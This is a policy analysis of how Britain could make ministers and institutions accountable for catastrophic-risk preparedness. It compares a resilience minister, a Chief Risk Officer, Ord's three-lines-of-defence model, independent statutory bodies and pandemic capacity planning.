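Success in emergencies may make the problem worse. In *Action stations*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Driscoll (2026) suggests that the UK rarely acts on lessons partly because it responds well to crises. Officials took 48 hours to design the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers idled by Covid-19. A minister who has seen a rescue like that may reasonably expect another.

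### Daily business and short tenures

The Institute for Government's report *Managing extreme risks* used interviews and a roundtable with officials and outside experts to examine what went wrong before Covid-19. Departments struggled to prioritise risks alongside day-to-day pressures, and coordination from the centre was weak. Outsiders scrutinised preparedness so little that its quality generally became clear only in a crisis. These findings rest on people's recollections after a disaster and cannot show how much a different arrangement would have helped. But they fit the incentives that Healy and Malhotra describe, since people complain about hospital waiting lists every week but don't complain about a missing pandemic plan until there is a pandemic.

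Ministers also change jobs quickly. During 2022, three people held the same junior Parliamentary Secretary post in the Cabinet Office, whose listed duties included resilience. The last of them, Alex Burghart, stayed until 2024. Abena Oppong-Asare then covered resilience in another Parliamentary Secretary post until 2025. Jarvis took over as Minister of State, and Angela Eagle succeeded him on 12 June 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial appointments* (2026).

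Eagle lasted about five weeks. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July, and Jarvis returned the next day as Minister of State (Security Minister). The six completed terms between 2022 and July 2026 therefore averaged about nine months at most. By the government's estimate of the odds of a "disease X" pandemic, a minister who serves nine months has roughly a 1 to 4 per cent chance of being in office when one begins. Successors would therefore receive almost all the benefit of that minister's preparations and almost all the blame for neglecting them.

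Ministers who make promises about preparedness can leave their jobs abruptly, as happened in July 2026. Eagle gave evidence on resilience to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (2026) on 16 July. That same week Darren Jones, then chief secretary to the prime minister, told Parliament that the government would hold an exercise in 2027 to practise for an attack on the UK. Within days both had left their jobs. The Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation* records that Burnham replaced all eight Cabinet Office ministers, but notes that a new prime minister usually makes big changes there and that Jarvis knew the department.

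None of this proves that turnover caused any particular gap in British preparations. Officials keep working when ministers leave, and a new minister may take up a subject that the last one ignored. Training can also help new ministers learn the job faster. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the government accepted a recommendation to train ministers in planning and crisis response. It promised to explore adding emergency planning to an existing masterclass programme, so that ministers could better monitor their departments' plans.

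### Each minister answers for their own risks

The simplest arrangement is to make each minister answerable for the risks in their own department's field, so that the health secretary answers for pandemics, the energy secretary for power cuts and so on. Each of them controls the relevant budget and laws, and knows the job is theirs. This also suits prevention, which often requires powers that no resilience minister would have. For example, only the foreign and defence secretaries could do much to reduce the chance of a nuclear war.

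Making a minister answerable works less well for preparations that need many departments at once. In 2016 the government ran Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. According to Driscoll, the Treasury had only limited input and the business department did not know the exercise was happening. Almost no departments acted on even the exercise's more modest advice, such as preparing their staff to work remotely. The health secretary could have answered for the health department's part, but not for whether civil servants in other departments had laptops for remote work.

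Someone also has to notice when a minister's answer is poor. Parallel Parliament's *Government Resilience Action Plan* records a peer asking whether anyone would be responsible for keeping lead departments' plans up to date. If ministers answer only for their own departments, they are also the main judges of whether their departments' plans are good enough.

### A minister who holds resilience with other duties

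Most British governments have also had a Cabinet Office minister who covers resilience among many other duties. Caroline Nokes, Minister for Government Resilience and Efficiency from 2017 to 2018, was also responsible for civil service staffing, shared services and spending controls. Since 2025 resilience has mostly been combined with security, and the Security Minister now works in both the Home Office and the Cabinet Office.

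Eagle defended this combination to the Lords committee. She argued that risks increasingly overlap, so a minister who also deals with terrorism and organised crime can see more of them than one who deals only with resilience. The argument is reasonable for sabotage and cyber-attacks, where the same hostile state may be behind several emergencies. It is much weaker for pandemics, eruptions and solar storms, which have little to do with policing. A minister responsible only for resilience could also look across every sector, so Eagle's argument is little reason not to appoint one.

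The greater danger is that the minister's other duties will take time and attention away from resilience. The current Security Minister's listed responsibilities include counter-terrorism, cyber crime, economic crime, extradition, online safety and the protection of MPs. Many of these require urgent decisions every day, so the minister can indefinitely postpone work that has no immediate deadline, such as preparing for a global food shortage.

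Overall responsibility for resilience policy has moved between senior posts above the junior minister. In April 2025 the government told Parliament that the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the senior minister in the Cabinet Office, held this responsibility (Parallel Parliament, *Emergencies*, 2025). By December the chief secretary to the prime minister held it (Parallel Parliament, *National Security*, 2025). Jones, who held that post, left the government in July 2026, and Civil Service World's *Louise Haigh given key centre-of-government role as Andy Burnham names cabinet* reported that Burnham had not filled the post.

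*Ministerial Appointments* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists Louise Haigh as First Secretary of State and Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, making her the most senior minister in the Cabinet Office. Jarvis speaks publicly for the government on resilience, as when he launched its advice to households in the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026). But the official description of his post gives only one Cabinet Office duty, coordinating national security policy, and does not mention resilience. The description of the Cabinet Office post he held from 2025 to 2026 listed both resilience and civil contingencies.

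### A Cabinet minister with no other job

The Lords committee wants a Cabinet minister responsible solely for resilience, supported by the Chief Resilience Officer. It blames fragmented leadership for the failure of national plans to lead consistently to action on the ground. According to UK Parliament, it also wants a single national strategy with clear responsibilities, common standards and measurable objectives, which would provide a clear basis for holding the minister to account.

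A minister responsible only for preparedness cannot use other duties as an excuse for neglecting it. Such a minister gains nothing by keeping quiet about a department's out-of-date flood or pandemic plan, whereas the department's own minister might. A seat in the Cabinet also gives the minister direct access to the prime minister and the chancellor, which junior ministers such as Eagle and Oppong-Asare did not have.

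An MP made a similar case in a 2026 Commons debate, using Denmark as the model (Westminster Brief, 2026). The MP said Denmark had long left each ministry to manage the risks in its own sector, as the UK largely does. In August 2024 the Danish government created a ministry of resilience and preparedness under a Cabinet minister, and within months it set up an agency under the ministry to bring scattered functions together. The MP complained that in Britain resilience was "everyone's second priority and nobody's first", and that departments added the word to funding bids to win bigger budgets. But the MP conceded that it was too early to know whether the Danish model produces better results.

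A reorganisation disrupts work at once, as staff move and old working relationships break, while its benefits may not appear until a disaster. A resilience minister might also have less power than the title suggests. Without a large budget or legal powers, the minister would have to persuade the health, energy and transport secretaries to spend their departments' money, and could lose every argument. The prime minister's support would matter more than the title, and the prime minister could withdraw it at any time.

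The minister might also concentrate on more familiar threats than global catastrophes, as the committee's own report largely does. Following its advice on supply chains would probably improve the country's ability to feed itself in a crisis, which would help after a large volcanic eruption, but the minister might never consider the risk of an eruption.

### A committee under the head of government

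The Covid-19 Inquiry preferred to make ministers answer to each other. In 2024 it recommended that the UK government and the devolved governments each set up a single Cabinet-level committee responsible for preparing for whole-system emergencies. Each government's leader or deputy leader would chair its committee, which would include the senior health minister and meet regularly, not only in a crisis. A single group of senior officials would report to the committee. The inquiry found that many overlapping bodies had handled preparedness before Covid-19, and it wanted the committee and the officials' group to replace most of them.

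The main attraction is that a prime minister, as chair, has the authority to settle a dispute between ministers of equal rank in one meeting. Other ministers also have to attend and explain themselves, so they cannot leave resilience to a colleague.

However, committees are easy to neglect. The UK once had a sub-committee of the National Security Council for threats, hazards and contingencies, but the government abolished it before Covid-19 arrived. When the 2021 Lords committee asked for its return, the government set up a new sub-committee, with the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster to chair its discussions of resilience on behalf of the prime minister. By July 2026 the equivalent body was called the National Security Council (Resilience), and Eagle told the Lords that the chief secretary to the prime minister convened all the necessary meetings on resilience.

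The government has marked the inquiry's recommendation on these structures as closed. But the arrangement Eagle described had less authority than the inquiry intended, because a chief secretary is neither the leader nor the deputy leader of a government. It would be closer to what the inquiry intended if Haigh took the chair, since as First Secretary of State she ranks ahead of other secretaries of state.

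Cabinet committees also meet in private, and their members share responsibility for what they decide. This helps ministers speak frankly, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether anyone raised a proposal or who blocked it. A committee can settle disputes between ministers, but Parliament still needs one person to question about the result.

### Would other ministers disengage?

The government's main objection to a resilience minister is that everyone else would leave the work to that minister. Roger Hargreaves, the Cabinet Office director who gave evidence beside Eagle, warned that under a wholly separate model people would see resilience as a distinct task instead of part of all their work. He made the same point about local government, where the police, councils and health services each have legal duties to prepare for emergencies. He argued that if Parliament created a new local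 body for this, these services would pass their responsibilities on to it. The Cabinet Office had similarly warned in 2022 that a chief risk officer might unintentionally weaken the accountability of the people who manage risks.

The objection has some force, because a busy transport secretary would gladly leave solar storms to a colleague. But Cygnus and the Institute for Government's interviews suggest that ministers were already disengaged under the existing system. A government can also make one minister responsible for overall preparedness while keeping the others responsible for their parts of it. The chancellor answers for the public finances, but every other minister still has to keep to a budget. They do so largely because the Treasury can refuse them money, so a resilience minister would need similar power over colleagues, such as the right to approve their plans or to publish an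 assessment of those plans.

Denmark's experience may eventually show whether the British government's objection is sound. The objection will look well founded if other Danish ministries cut their own spending and staff for preparedness after 2024, but the government will need a better argument if they did not. Eagle said that ministers had "an open mind" about how the structure should evolve. She gave evidence before the change of prime minister and before the committee reported, so the current government need not hold to that position.

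### A yearly statement by the prime minister

The Lords committee also wants the prime minister to give Parliament an annual statement on resilience. Every department would first have to report on its own preparations, and someone would have to resolve the contradictions between those reports. The statement would also give ministers who have spent money on prevention a rare chance to get credit for it. If voters overlook preparedness because they never hear about it, the statement might lead them to give it a little more weight.

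Governments have tried something like this with less senior ministers. In December 2022 the UK government promised an annual statement to Parliament on risks and resilience, and a minister repeated the promise in a debate the following month (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023). In September 2023 Lord Harris of Haringey, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, was still asking when the statement would come (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, gave it that December.

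The government elected in 2024 changed the form of reporting. Pat McFadden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, announced a strategy in July 2025, as the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2025) records. A year later the Cabinet Office published a progress report on it, with a foreword by the Security Minister. Parliament has therefore received fairly regular reports, but from successive ministers and against changing promises, so it is hard to tell whether the country is better prepared than in 2022.

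A prime minister could easily turn the statement into a list of achievements. To make that harder, the committee wants the government to publish how the UK performs against NATO's seven baseline requirements for civil preparedness. The UK signed up to these in 2016, and they cover essentials such as food, water and energy. Reporting the same measures every year would reveal a decline. They would still reveal little about how prepared the UK is for catastrophes that begin with a pathogen or a volcano, so the government would need to add others, such as how many weeks the country could feed itself without imports.

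### Signs that accountability is real

Under any of these arrangements, Parliament needs the name of one minister, not just a committee, who would have to explain why the government had not prepared for, say, a worldwide harvest failure. The duty should pass to a successor on the day the minister leaves, so that it survives a reshuffle.

The government should then publish that minister's duties in terms specific enough for MPs to check, such as keeping a tested plan for each catastrophic risk. A single word such as "resilience" in a job description is too vague to hold anyone to. The description also has to be current. The update history of the Cabinet Office's *Government ministers and responsibilities* (2012), the official list of ministers' roles, shows no new version of the list between March 2025 and October 2026. In that time, overall responsibility for resilience moved to a different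 post and the country changed its prime minister.

Regular reports are useful only if the minister can't choose their timing or contents. A fixed date prevents a government from waiting for good news, and a record of last year's promises shows which ones it has quietly dropped.

Control of money is probably the hardest of these conditions to meet. The 2021 Lords committee accused the Treasury and spending departments of discouraging long-term spending on prevention, and asked for a spending target for resilience. The government agreed with "the principle of investing in resilience" and promised to explore this further, but didn't commit to a particular sum. A minister who can't move money between departments, or at least insist that the chancellor hear the case, is answerable for results that somebody else controls.

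Ministers have to face consequences for poor preparation before a disaster happens. Voters seldom punish it in advance, so the pressure has to come from a prime minister willing to dismiss ministers over it, or from parliamentary committees and auditors who can embarrass them. Short tenures weaken this pressure, because a minister who neglected a plan has usually moved on by the time anyone discovers the neglect. A government could reduce the problem by requiring departing ministers to sign a short public record of the gaps they knew about and what they had done to close them. Successors could not then plead ignorance of those gaps, and Parliament could question the minister responsible, even one who had left office.

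## Designing the central and independent bodies

A departing minister's record of known gaps is useful only if someone keeps it, reads it and can ask why a gap hasn't been fixed. Departments cannot easily do this for each other, so most reformers want a central office, an independent body or both. Few governments have set up either for catastrophic risks. The best evidence on how such bodies perform comes from institutions that do similar work on climate change, public finances and civil defence.

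### Work that departments leave undone

Someone has to consider all the risks together. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, point out that every department thinks its own risks are important, so only a body that looks at all the risks can set priorities or spot a measure that would help with several. Someone also has to challenge risk owners and take responsibility for any hazard without an owner until a department takes it on.

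Governments also need someone to give advice in public. According to Westminster Brief, an MP complained in a 2026 Commons debate that Britain had systems to assess threats and manage emergencies, but nobody whose job was to tell people what threats they faced and what the government was doing about them.

The last job is to preserve knowledge when governments change, and British experience shows how hard this is. The Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat handled both crises and long-term resilience for 20 years. The government split it in two in 2022, then merged crisis and resilience work again in 2025. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 22 June 2023* (2023), Roger Hargreaves, a Cabinet Office director, called the split "quite a finely balanced decision" and said that several earlier reviews had favoured a single team. There are good arguments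 for both structures, but each reorganisation risks losing the people who remember why earlier plans failed.

Many designs use more than one body because a central office and a public adviser need different qualities. Ministers must trust the central office enough to show it secret plans, while the adviser must be free to embarrass those ministers.

### The three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management among three groups. In a bank, the staff who make loans manage the risk of those loans. A separate risk department sets limits and challenges the lenders. Auditors, who answer to the board, check the work of both. The people closest to a risk know the most about it but may want to play it down, so companies add two groups with less to gain from doing so.

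*Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (Ord, 2021) applied this model to the British government. Toby Ord was a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. He roughly estimates a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, with most of the risk coming from advanced AI (1 in 10) and engineered pandemics (1 in 30). The case for reform does not depend on those numbers. The paper includes research by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who found that the UK had no set process, body of expertise or oversight mechanism to ensure that departments' risk plans were adequate.

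#### Eight units inside departments

Ord would first strengthen the departments that own risks by creating eight small units.

| Unit | Proposed home | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Business department | Safety research, tracking progress, recruiting technical experts |
| Biological security | Health department | Biological weapons as well as natural pandemics |
| Extreme climate change | Business or environment department | Warming of more than 6°C |
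| Defence and cyber security | Defence ministry | Keeping AI out of nuclear command systems; frequent exercises |
| Electrical grid | Business department or Cabinet Office | Solar storms, electromagnetic pulses, cyber-attacks |
| Research | UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder | Research on AI and biosecurity; better forecasting |
| Risk management | Cabinet Office or Treasury | Better assessment methods and longer-term spending rules |
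| International | Foreign Office | Nuclear safeguards; a treaty on risks to humanity's future |

Each unit would have two to six civil servants, or 16 to 48 across the eight units. They would belong fully to their departments and try to get colleagues to take extreme risks seriously. A unit like this could give a hazard the internal advocate it lacks when officials draw up the national assessment. But most of the hazard units deal with particular causes, and none of the eight is responsible for feeding the country after a nuclear war or a supereruption.

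#### A Chief Risk Officer

A Chief Risk Officer, supported by an Office for Risk Management, would oversee the departments and be the single person accountable for how the government manages extreme risks. The officer would assign risks to ministers, hold them to account for their response and make sure that departments' plans were adequate. The office would train officials, lend experts to departments and regularly assess how vulnerable the country was to each risk. Ord wants the officer to be someone very senior who cares more about extreme risks than about the next promotion, and who has vocal support from politicians and from the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service.

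#### A National Extreme Risks Institute

The institute would be legally independent of the government and able to raise its own money. Its staff of 13 would include technical experts and former civil servants who know what kind of recommendation a department can act on. It would audit the system and send its advice to the Chief Risk Officer. Its head would also chair a committee overseeing that officer, who would report to both the committee and the Cabinet Secretary. Ord copied this dual reporting line from companies, where chief risk officers often report to both the chief executive and the chair of a board committee.

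Suppose the health department planned for a new virus on the assumption that contact tracing would contain it, as British officials once did. The biological security unit might question the assumption first. If it didn't, the Chief Risk Officer's staff could find the weakness when they reviewed the plan, and the officer would press the health secretary to fix it. If they missed it too, the institute could still catch it in an audit.

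#### What it would cost

Ord estimates that a minimum version would cost £8.26 million. Of this, £4.12 million would pay for the units, the office and the institute, and £4.14 million would let the Chief Risk Officer start making changes. The paper's summary describes only the first sum as annual, but an annex describes both as annual. If both are annual, the total is only about 12p a year per person in the UK.

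If preventing a death is valued at an illustrative £2 million, the whole system would justify its cost by preventing about four deaths a year on average. Reducing the yearly chance of a disaster that killed everyone in Britain by about 1 in 17 million would be enough. That threshold is so low that cost is a poor reason to reject the plan. But nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so the calculation can't show that the plan would work.

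#### Weak points in the design

The Chief Risk Officer's power over ministers would be the hardest part to put into practice, because in Britain only the prime minister can give a minister a new responsibility. The officer could advise on who should be responsible for a risk but could not impose the choice.

It is also unclear where the officer would sit in government. Ord would ideally build the office out of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which was part of the Cabinet Office, but also make the officer's team a public body outside any department. A team inside the Cabinet Office would have access to more information than one outside it, but would depend more on ministers.

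The institute might judge its own recommendations, because the Chief Risk Officer's duties include carrying them out. A witness quoted by UK Parliament described a similar system for a new pathogen, with a risk owner, an empowered overseer outside the department and independent experts, but in that system the experts would be accountable to Parliament. An auditor that reported to Parliament would have less reason to protect the Chief Risk Officer's reputation or its own advice.

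Many banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 crisis. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the system had created a false sense of security, partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge colleagues who brought in the profits. This supports Ord's insistence on a powerful officer, and suggests that a government could build all three lines and still have nobody willing to tell a minister that a plan would not work.

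### Chief Risk Officer or Chief Resilience Officer

In December 2021 the House of Lords committee on extreme risks proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. According to Resilience First (2021), a business network, the office would independently analyse how prepared the country was. A member of the committee told the House of Lords that a standing council of experts would challenge the office and give it strategic direction. The office would have been a non-departmental body at arm's length from ministers, so it would have combined much of Ord's central office with much of the institute. Buller (2023) supported the idea in *UK National Resilience*, arguing that resilience needs far longer than a four-year political cycle.

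The government feared that such an officer would weaken risk owners' accountability and turned the proposal down. In January 2023 a minister told peers that the government had not chosen to set up a new body but would address the spirit of the proposal, according to Parallel Parliament.

The Lords committee that reported in November 2026 asked instead for a Chief Resilience Officer, who would work inside the government under a Cabinet minister. A risk officer mainly judges whether departments have understood and reduced their risks, whereas a resilience officer mainly prepares the country for them. The new title suits the committee's diagnosis, since its report calls for better command and control to turn national plans into coordinated action on the ground, and for regional centres to connect national decisions with local services, according to UK Parliament.

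*A strong foundation for national resilience*, an article by Field, a specialist at PA Consulting, had already proposed a single government body under a Chief Resilience Officer. The officer would be responsible for the quality of resilience work in every department and, as far as devolution allows, in local bodies.

The change of title could matter a good deal for global catastrophes. A resilience officer might build up food reserves or backup communications but would have no obvious role in laboratory safety or nuclear diplomacy, which reduce the chance of a disaster. The government could also give the officer a duty to check prevention, but the title does not necessarily imply one. The 2026 proposal would give the centre more authority, but an official who serves a minister could not provide the independent challenge that the 2021 committee wanted.

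### Seven criteria from New Zealand

Boyd and Wilson approached the problem from the other end. They listed seven obstacles to governing extreme risks and worked out what qualities a new body would need to overcome them:

- **Anticipatory:** it looks for disasters that have never happened as well as familiar ones.
- **Central:** it brings information on all the risks together and compares them.
- **Coordinating:** it gets departments and other sectors to work together.
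- **Apolitical:** its advice does not depend on elections or on what suits ministers.
- **Transparent:** it publishes its reasoning so that outsiders can find mistakes.
- **Adaptive:** it changes its methods as knowledge and technology change.
- **Accountable:** someone answers for how well it understands and deals with the risks.

They then compared eight possible structures for New Zealand.

| Structure | Main attraction | Main weakness |
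|---|---|---|
| Risk team in the prime minister's department | Already exists, close to top decision-makers | Secretive; open to political use |
| Parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks | Independent, with wide powers and a duty to report | Ministers could ignore the advice |
| Parliamentary select committee | Likely to last; can hold inquiries | Inherently political |
| Commission, like the one on climate change | Independent advice and a clear owner for it | Outside the core of government |
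| Team under the chief science adviser | Specialist skills that every ministry could use | Work can change with the adviser or government |
| Ministry for the Future | Most expertise in one place | Its minister controls it; weak across departments |
| Auditor-General | Already exists, apolitical, reports to Parliament | Risk would be one duty among many |
| Futures advisers in every ministry | Expertise close to each subject | Nobody compares the risks |

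Boyd and Wilson prefer a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, possibly working with a select committee. Like New Zealand's environment commissioner, this commissioner would be an officer of Parliament and so free of the electoral cycle.

Their comparison somewhat favours a commissioner, because they assess several existing bodies on their records and the commissioner on its design. They write that a commissioner "could satisfy the required features by design", but the same might be true of a carefully drafted commission. They mark a commission down as "not sufficiently central", although a commissioner would also be outside the government. They do accept that other structures could work if designed to meet all seven criteria.

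The criteria also conflict. The risk team in the prime minister's department is the most central of the eight but among the most exposed to politics. Boyd and Wilson do not say how to weigh the criteria against each other, so their list is more useful as questions to ask about a proposed body than as a way to choose the best one.

Boyd and Wilson's most useful evidence is about how such bodies fail. A series of reports on understanding risk by New Zealand's chief science adviser stopped when the adviser's term ended and the government changed. An unsympathetic government made a public health advisory committee powerless, even though the committee had a basis in law. Ministers have sometimes seemed to ignore the environment commissioner, whose office is the model for the one Boyd and Wilson want. They conclude that a new body needs a named leader, access to the prime minister and Parliament,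 and a law that guarantees its funding and sets when it reports. These conditions address most of these failures, but a law can't make ministers follow the body's advice.

### The Covid-19 Inquiry's statutory body

Baroness Hallett ended the Covid-19 Inquiry's first set of recommendations with a UK-wide independent body for whole-system emergencies. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chair’s Statement*, she presented it as the most important of the ten. Parliament would create it by law, so ministers could not quietly close it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* list four tasks for it:

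- giving the UK and devolved governments independent strategic advice on preparedness
- consulting voluntary groups and local directors of public health on protecting vulnerable people
- assessing how well prepared the country is
- recommending what capacity and capabilities it will need.

Because legislation takes time, Hallett wanted an interim body within 12 months, which would have meant by July 2025. *ActNow SaveLives 2024* (2024), a campaign document based on evidence to the inquiry, called for both an independent National Office for Resilience and a secretary of state for resilience. The two fit together well because the office could publish its findings and the minister would have to answer for them.

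In its January 2025 reply, the UK Government accepted that independent strategic advice and assessment were essential, but did not agree to create the body. It said it would always be responsible for policy and spending, and would take more time to work out the right arrangement. *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) described this as a swerve.

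The point about responsibility is correct but does not count against the proposal, because Hallett's body would advise, assess and recommend, and ministers would make the decisions. A better objection is that the inquiry did not show that a similar body had prevented a disaster elsewhere.

Meanwhile the government offered eight standing groups of scientific and technical experts, each with an independent chair. A minister presented them to Parliament as a way to combat groupthink (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government promised that the groups could set their own agendas and that officials would respond to their advice. This is an improvement on experts who only answer departments' questions. But the groups advise on the classified risk assessment, so they would perform only part of the first task on Hallett's list, and none is responsible for telling the public whether the country is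 prepared.

The government also tracks its own progress on the inquiry's recommendations through a public dashboard, which accompanies the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025). The dashboard makes delays easier to see, but the government still decides which recommendations count as finished, and an independent assessor could disagree.

### What comparable bodies have achieved

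#### The Climate Change Committee

Parliament created the UK's Climate Change Committee in the Climate Change Act 2008. The committee advises on carbon budgets, which are legal limits on emissions over five-year periods, and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers can reject its advice, but they must publish their reasons if they set a budget at a different level, and must reply to its progress reports. Parliament set each of the first six budgets at the level the committee recommended, and the UK met the first three.

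Other causes also cut emissions, including the 2008 recession and the falling cost of wind power, so the committee deserves only part of the credit. But it clearly helped keep a long-term policy in place under several prime ministers. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) quotes Sir Oliver Letwin's call for a national resilience act modelled on the Climate Change Act. He wanted one because he had seen short-term politics block serious efforts on resilience.

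The committee also reports on how well the country is adapting to floods, heat and other effects of climate change, which is closer to disaster preparedness. It has had far less success in this role, and found the UK's preparations inadequate in 2023 and again in 2025. The same Act covers both jobs but sets a binding numerical limit only for emissions. This suggests that expert advice has much more effect when the law also sets a target. A resilience act without targets might produce excellent reports without making the country much better prepared.

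A law does not guarantee that a body will last. The Conservative Party supported the Climate Change Act in 2008 but promised in 2025 to repeal it.

#### The Office for Budget Responsibility

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the official forecasts for the UK's economy and public finances since 2010. Before then, chancellors made the forecasts themselves and could be tempted to make them too optimistic. The OBR doesn't recommend policies, but it has a legal right to the government information it needs, and a committee of MPs can veto the appointment or dismissal of its chair.

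The OBR's hardest test came in September 2022, when the government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast. Alarmed by both the tax cuts and the missing forecast, investors sold government bonds. Borrowing costs rose sharply, and the prime minister dismissed the chancellor three weeks later. In 2024 Parliament gave the OBR the right to assess major tax and spending plans even if the Treasury didn't ask it to.

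The case shows that ignoring an adviser can damage a government even when the adviser has no power to give orders. But the bond market reacted within hours, which strengthened the OBR's position. Investors don't sell government bonds because a pandemic plan is out of date, so an independent body for catastrophic risks would have to rely on Parliament, the press and its own reputation.

#### Sweden's civil defence agency

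Sweden merged three organisations into a single civil contingencies agency in 2009, and renamed it in 2026 to emphasise civil defence. The agency trains officials, supports local authorities, helps agencies coordinate and sends every household a booklet on how to prepare for crisis or war. British politicians often admire this work, which shows that a permanent agency can advise the public frankly over many years.

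Sweden's experience with leadership is less encouraging. The agency was more than ten years old when Covid-19 arrived, but it could not order other agencies to act. Each Swedish authority remains responsible for its own field in a crisis, and the Public Health Agency dominated the response. A national commission concluded in 2022 that the government should have taken the lead from the start.

### Closeness to power and independence

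A central office can see classified plans, attend the meetings where ministers make decisions, and correct a mistake before it becomes policy, but its staff depend on those ministers for their budgets and careers. An independent body can publish an unwelcome finding, but officials may share as little as possible with it, and it may learn of decisions too late to change them.

The OBR's design makes this choice less stark. Like the OBR, a body for catastrophic risks could have a legal right to see departments' plans, staff with security clearance, and a chair whom ministers could not dismiss alone. It could publish its conclusions and give the sensitive details to a few cleared members of Parliament. But it could not run a meeting between departments or take charge of a risk that no department owns, so a government would still need a strong central team. That team should not also judge the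 preparations it coordinates, because few people report candidly on their own failures.

### One body or several

A single body for all hazards can compare them, notice those that no one is responsible for, and see how one emergency might set off another. The 2026 Lords committee thought this last task was urgent and complained that most British plans still address one crisis at a time.

Specialist bodies have more expertise in their subjects than general ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, employs technical staff whom a general risk office would struggle to recruit. Ord's institute would have to cover AI, pathogens, power grids, nuclear war and climate change with 13 people, some of them in support roles. The Climate Change Committee and the OBR each have several times as many staff for a single field.

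A general body may also come to focus on the emergencies in the news. Boyd and Wilson want their commissioner to deal solely with extreme risks because ordinary floods and cyber-attacks could easily fill the year. A small general body could still work if it commissioned specialists instead of employing them all, and if the law required it to report regularly on the most severe risks, including any that had not occurred for centuries.

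### Advice and powers to direct

Some reformers want a body that does more than advise ministers. Boor, in *Written evidence (NLR0007)*, proposed a permanent, Cabinet-level Office of National Resilience that would set national standards and verify that the government and industry met them. Powers like these would avoid the problem that ministers can ignore advice.

They would also let unelected officials commit public money. A body that could order a hospital reserve or a food stockpile would not have to raise the taxes to pay for it or decide which other service to cut. It would probably order too much, since people would blame it for a shortage but not for the cost. Ministers would also have an excuse not to act whenever the body had not ordered them to.

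The Climate Change Act offers a compromise. Parliament sets the goal, experts advise on how to reach it, and ministers decide but must explain themselves in public by a fixed date. It is harder to set a goal for preparedness than for emissions, which are measured in tonnes, because no single number captures how ready a country is for a pandemic, a solar storm and a harvest failure. Departments would also concentrate on whatever the law required them to measure. Parliament could start with a few important targets that are easy to check, such as how many weeks' supply of essential medicines the country holds, and have the independent body review every few years whether they are still the right ones.

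### Adding to a crowded system

The strongest practical argument against a new body is that Britain already has many overlapping ones. The prime minister created another ministerial committee, the National Security Council (Resilience), in July 2024, according to the Cabinet Office. Hallett asked governments both to reduce the number of structures and to add a statutory body. Every new organisation needs staff, meetings and papers, which often take officials away from writing the plans.

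The two requests are compatible if the new body does something the existing ones do not. Most of the existing groups coordinate work inside the government, so a new body that mainly held more coordination meetings would duplicate them. National audit offices examine public bodies from outside, but resilience is only one of many subjects they cover. A body that published regular judgements on the country's readiness for catastrophic risks would therefore fill a gap.

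The government could also build the new body largely from what it already has, by moving the eight expert groups into it. It could let the groups publish their advice, and it could close any committee whose work they duplicated. Hallett's plan for an interim version would allow a trial before legislation. After two years, Parliament could ask what the body had found that departments, ministers and existing advisers had missed, and whether anyone had acted on it.

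## Turning assessments into plans, funding and tested capability

An independent body can report that a country has too few hospital beds for a pandemic or no plan for a worldwide harvest failure, but departments still have to fill those gaps. For each risk they decide how much to spend on preventing it and how much on preparing for it. They then work out what they would need, pay for it and practise using it. British officials call the result a capability, meaning the equipment, skilled people and infrastructure for a particular job in an emergency. To count as a capability, a stockpile of masks also needs people who can deliver them and hospital staff who know how to fit them.

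### Choosing between prevention and preparation

Prevention lowers the chance of a disaster and preparation lowers the damage, so doing more of one makes the other less valuable. A government that halves the chance of a pandemic halves the expected deaths. If it then also halves the number of people who would die in a pandemic, it prevents only another quarter of the original expected deaths. It therefore makes sense to keep comparing the next prevention measure with the next preparation measure instead of settling permanently on one approach.

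Governments sometimes have little choice between prevention and preparation. They can only prepare for a supereruption. No preparation would help anyone after human extinction, so for an existential risk, a government has to prevent the disaster or stop it before it becomes irreversible.

Governments can both prevent pandemics and prepare for them. The UK Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) includes some prevention, such as controlling animal diseases before they spread to people and sending medical teams to contain outbreaks abroad. But its five goals are planning, community protection, tests and treatments, surveillance, and support for health and care services, so most of its actions matter only once a disease is spreading. Preparation is easier to defend in a budget than prevention, because officials can count masks but can't show that an inspection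 abroad prevented a pandemic.

### From a worst case to a list of capabilities

Planners next agree on planning assumptions, the figures every department will prepare for. Without them, the health service might plan for twice as many patients as the ambulance service. For a respiratory pandemic without countermeasures, the UK's assumptions are that 50 per cent of the population would fall ill, 1.34 million people would be hospitalised and 840,000 would die.

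These totals become useful when planners turn them into daily needs. Suppose the wave lasts 15 weeks and each patient spends eight days in hospital. The 1.34 million patients would need 10.7 million days of hospital care in total, which would require about 102,000 beds on an average day and perhaps twice that at the peak. England has about 100,000 general and acute beds, and more than 90 per cent are usually full. Even if countermeasures cut admissions by three-quarters, patients would still need about 25,000 extra beds on an average day.

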